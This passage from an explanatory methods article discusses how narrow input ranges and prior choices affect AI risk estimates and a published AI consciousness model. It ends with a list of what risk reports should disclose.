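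The narrow ranges also affected the risk estimates. In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large firms, expected harm was lower with current AI than without it. The language models' explanation was that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the ranges. The PERT example shows how this can happen. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 50 groups but narrows the range to 35–65, the mean falls from 70 to 50, even though nobody has argued that there will be fewer groups.

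Before relying on a ranking, a modeller can widen each range in turn by the same factor and check whether the order changes. Widening one range at a time misses errors that affect several inputs at once, such as a wrong assumption about how capable AI systems will be.

### A published prior sweep

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more thorough published examples. It concerns AI consciousness, but its method also applies to risk models. The model combines expert judgments on up to 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself, with 13 views of what consciousness is. It starts with a prior probability that a system is conscious, set at one in six for every system as standard, and updates it on the indicators. With that prior, the median posterior was 85% for humans, 49% for chickens, 8% for the language models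 of 2024 and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

The team then repeated the analysis with priors of 10%, 50% and 90%, using both a weakly held and a firmly held version of the 50% prior. For humans, the posterior rose from 85% to 95% with a prior of 50%, and to near certainty with 90%. The result for language models depends much more on the prior. Shiller and colleagues report that the evidence was 0.43 times as probable if language models are conscious as if they are not. Multiplying the prior odds by 0.43 gives posteriors of about 5%, 30% and 79% for priors of 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. The team therefore does not endorse the 8% as an estimate.

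Changing the prior did not change the order of the four systems, and it almost never changed the direction in which the evidence moved the probability. The one exception was a view that ties consciousness to repeated processing loops. On that view, the evidence raised the probability for language models under the weak 50% prior and lowered it under the firm one.

This stability is less impressive than it sounds. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is less probable if a system is conscious than if it is not lowers the probability of consciousness for any prior other than 0 or 1. The order of the systems is also nearly guaranteed if they all start from the same prior. But someone who started with 5% for chickens and 50% for language models would end with about 20% and 30%, reversing the order.

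Varying the assumed strength of each piece of evidence is a harder test, because it can change the likelihood. The team reduced its nine categories of strength to five and reran the model for 11 of the 13 views. The updates kept the same direction, but some became much smaller. On one prominent theory, the probability that humans are conscious fell from about 80% to about 40%. A risk modeller who copies this method should therefore vary the strength of the evidence as well as the starting probability.

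### What a risk report should state

Outsiders can run these tests only if the report contains what they need. Tak and colleagues looked at 58 articles mentioning Bayesian methods in one month's output of an astronomy journal. Only 17 included the standard plots on which a reader can spot a pile-up, and seven of those showed a problem at a bound. A report on AI risk should give:

- the distribution, parameters and bounds of every input, and which of the bounds are natural and which assumed
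- the experts' original answers, their confidence in each range, and whether the model treats a best guess as a mean, a median or a mode
- the likelihood, if there is one, and which data went into it
- which inputs the simulation draws independently, and how it links the others
- plots of the full posterior or output distribution, along with its mean and median
- every alternative prior and bound that the team tried, including those that changed the conclusion
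- the code, and the data where the team can release them safely.

Shiller and colleagues have published their model's code and a script for the sensitivity tests, so a reader who rejects the prior of one in six can enter a different one.
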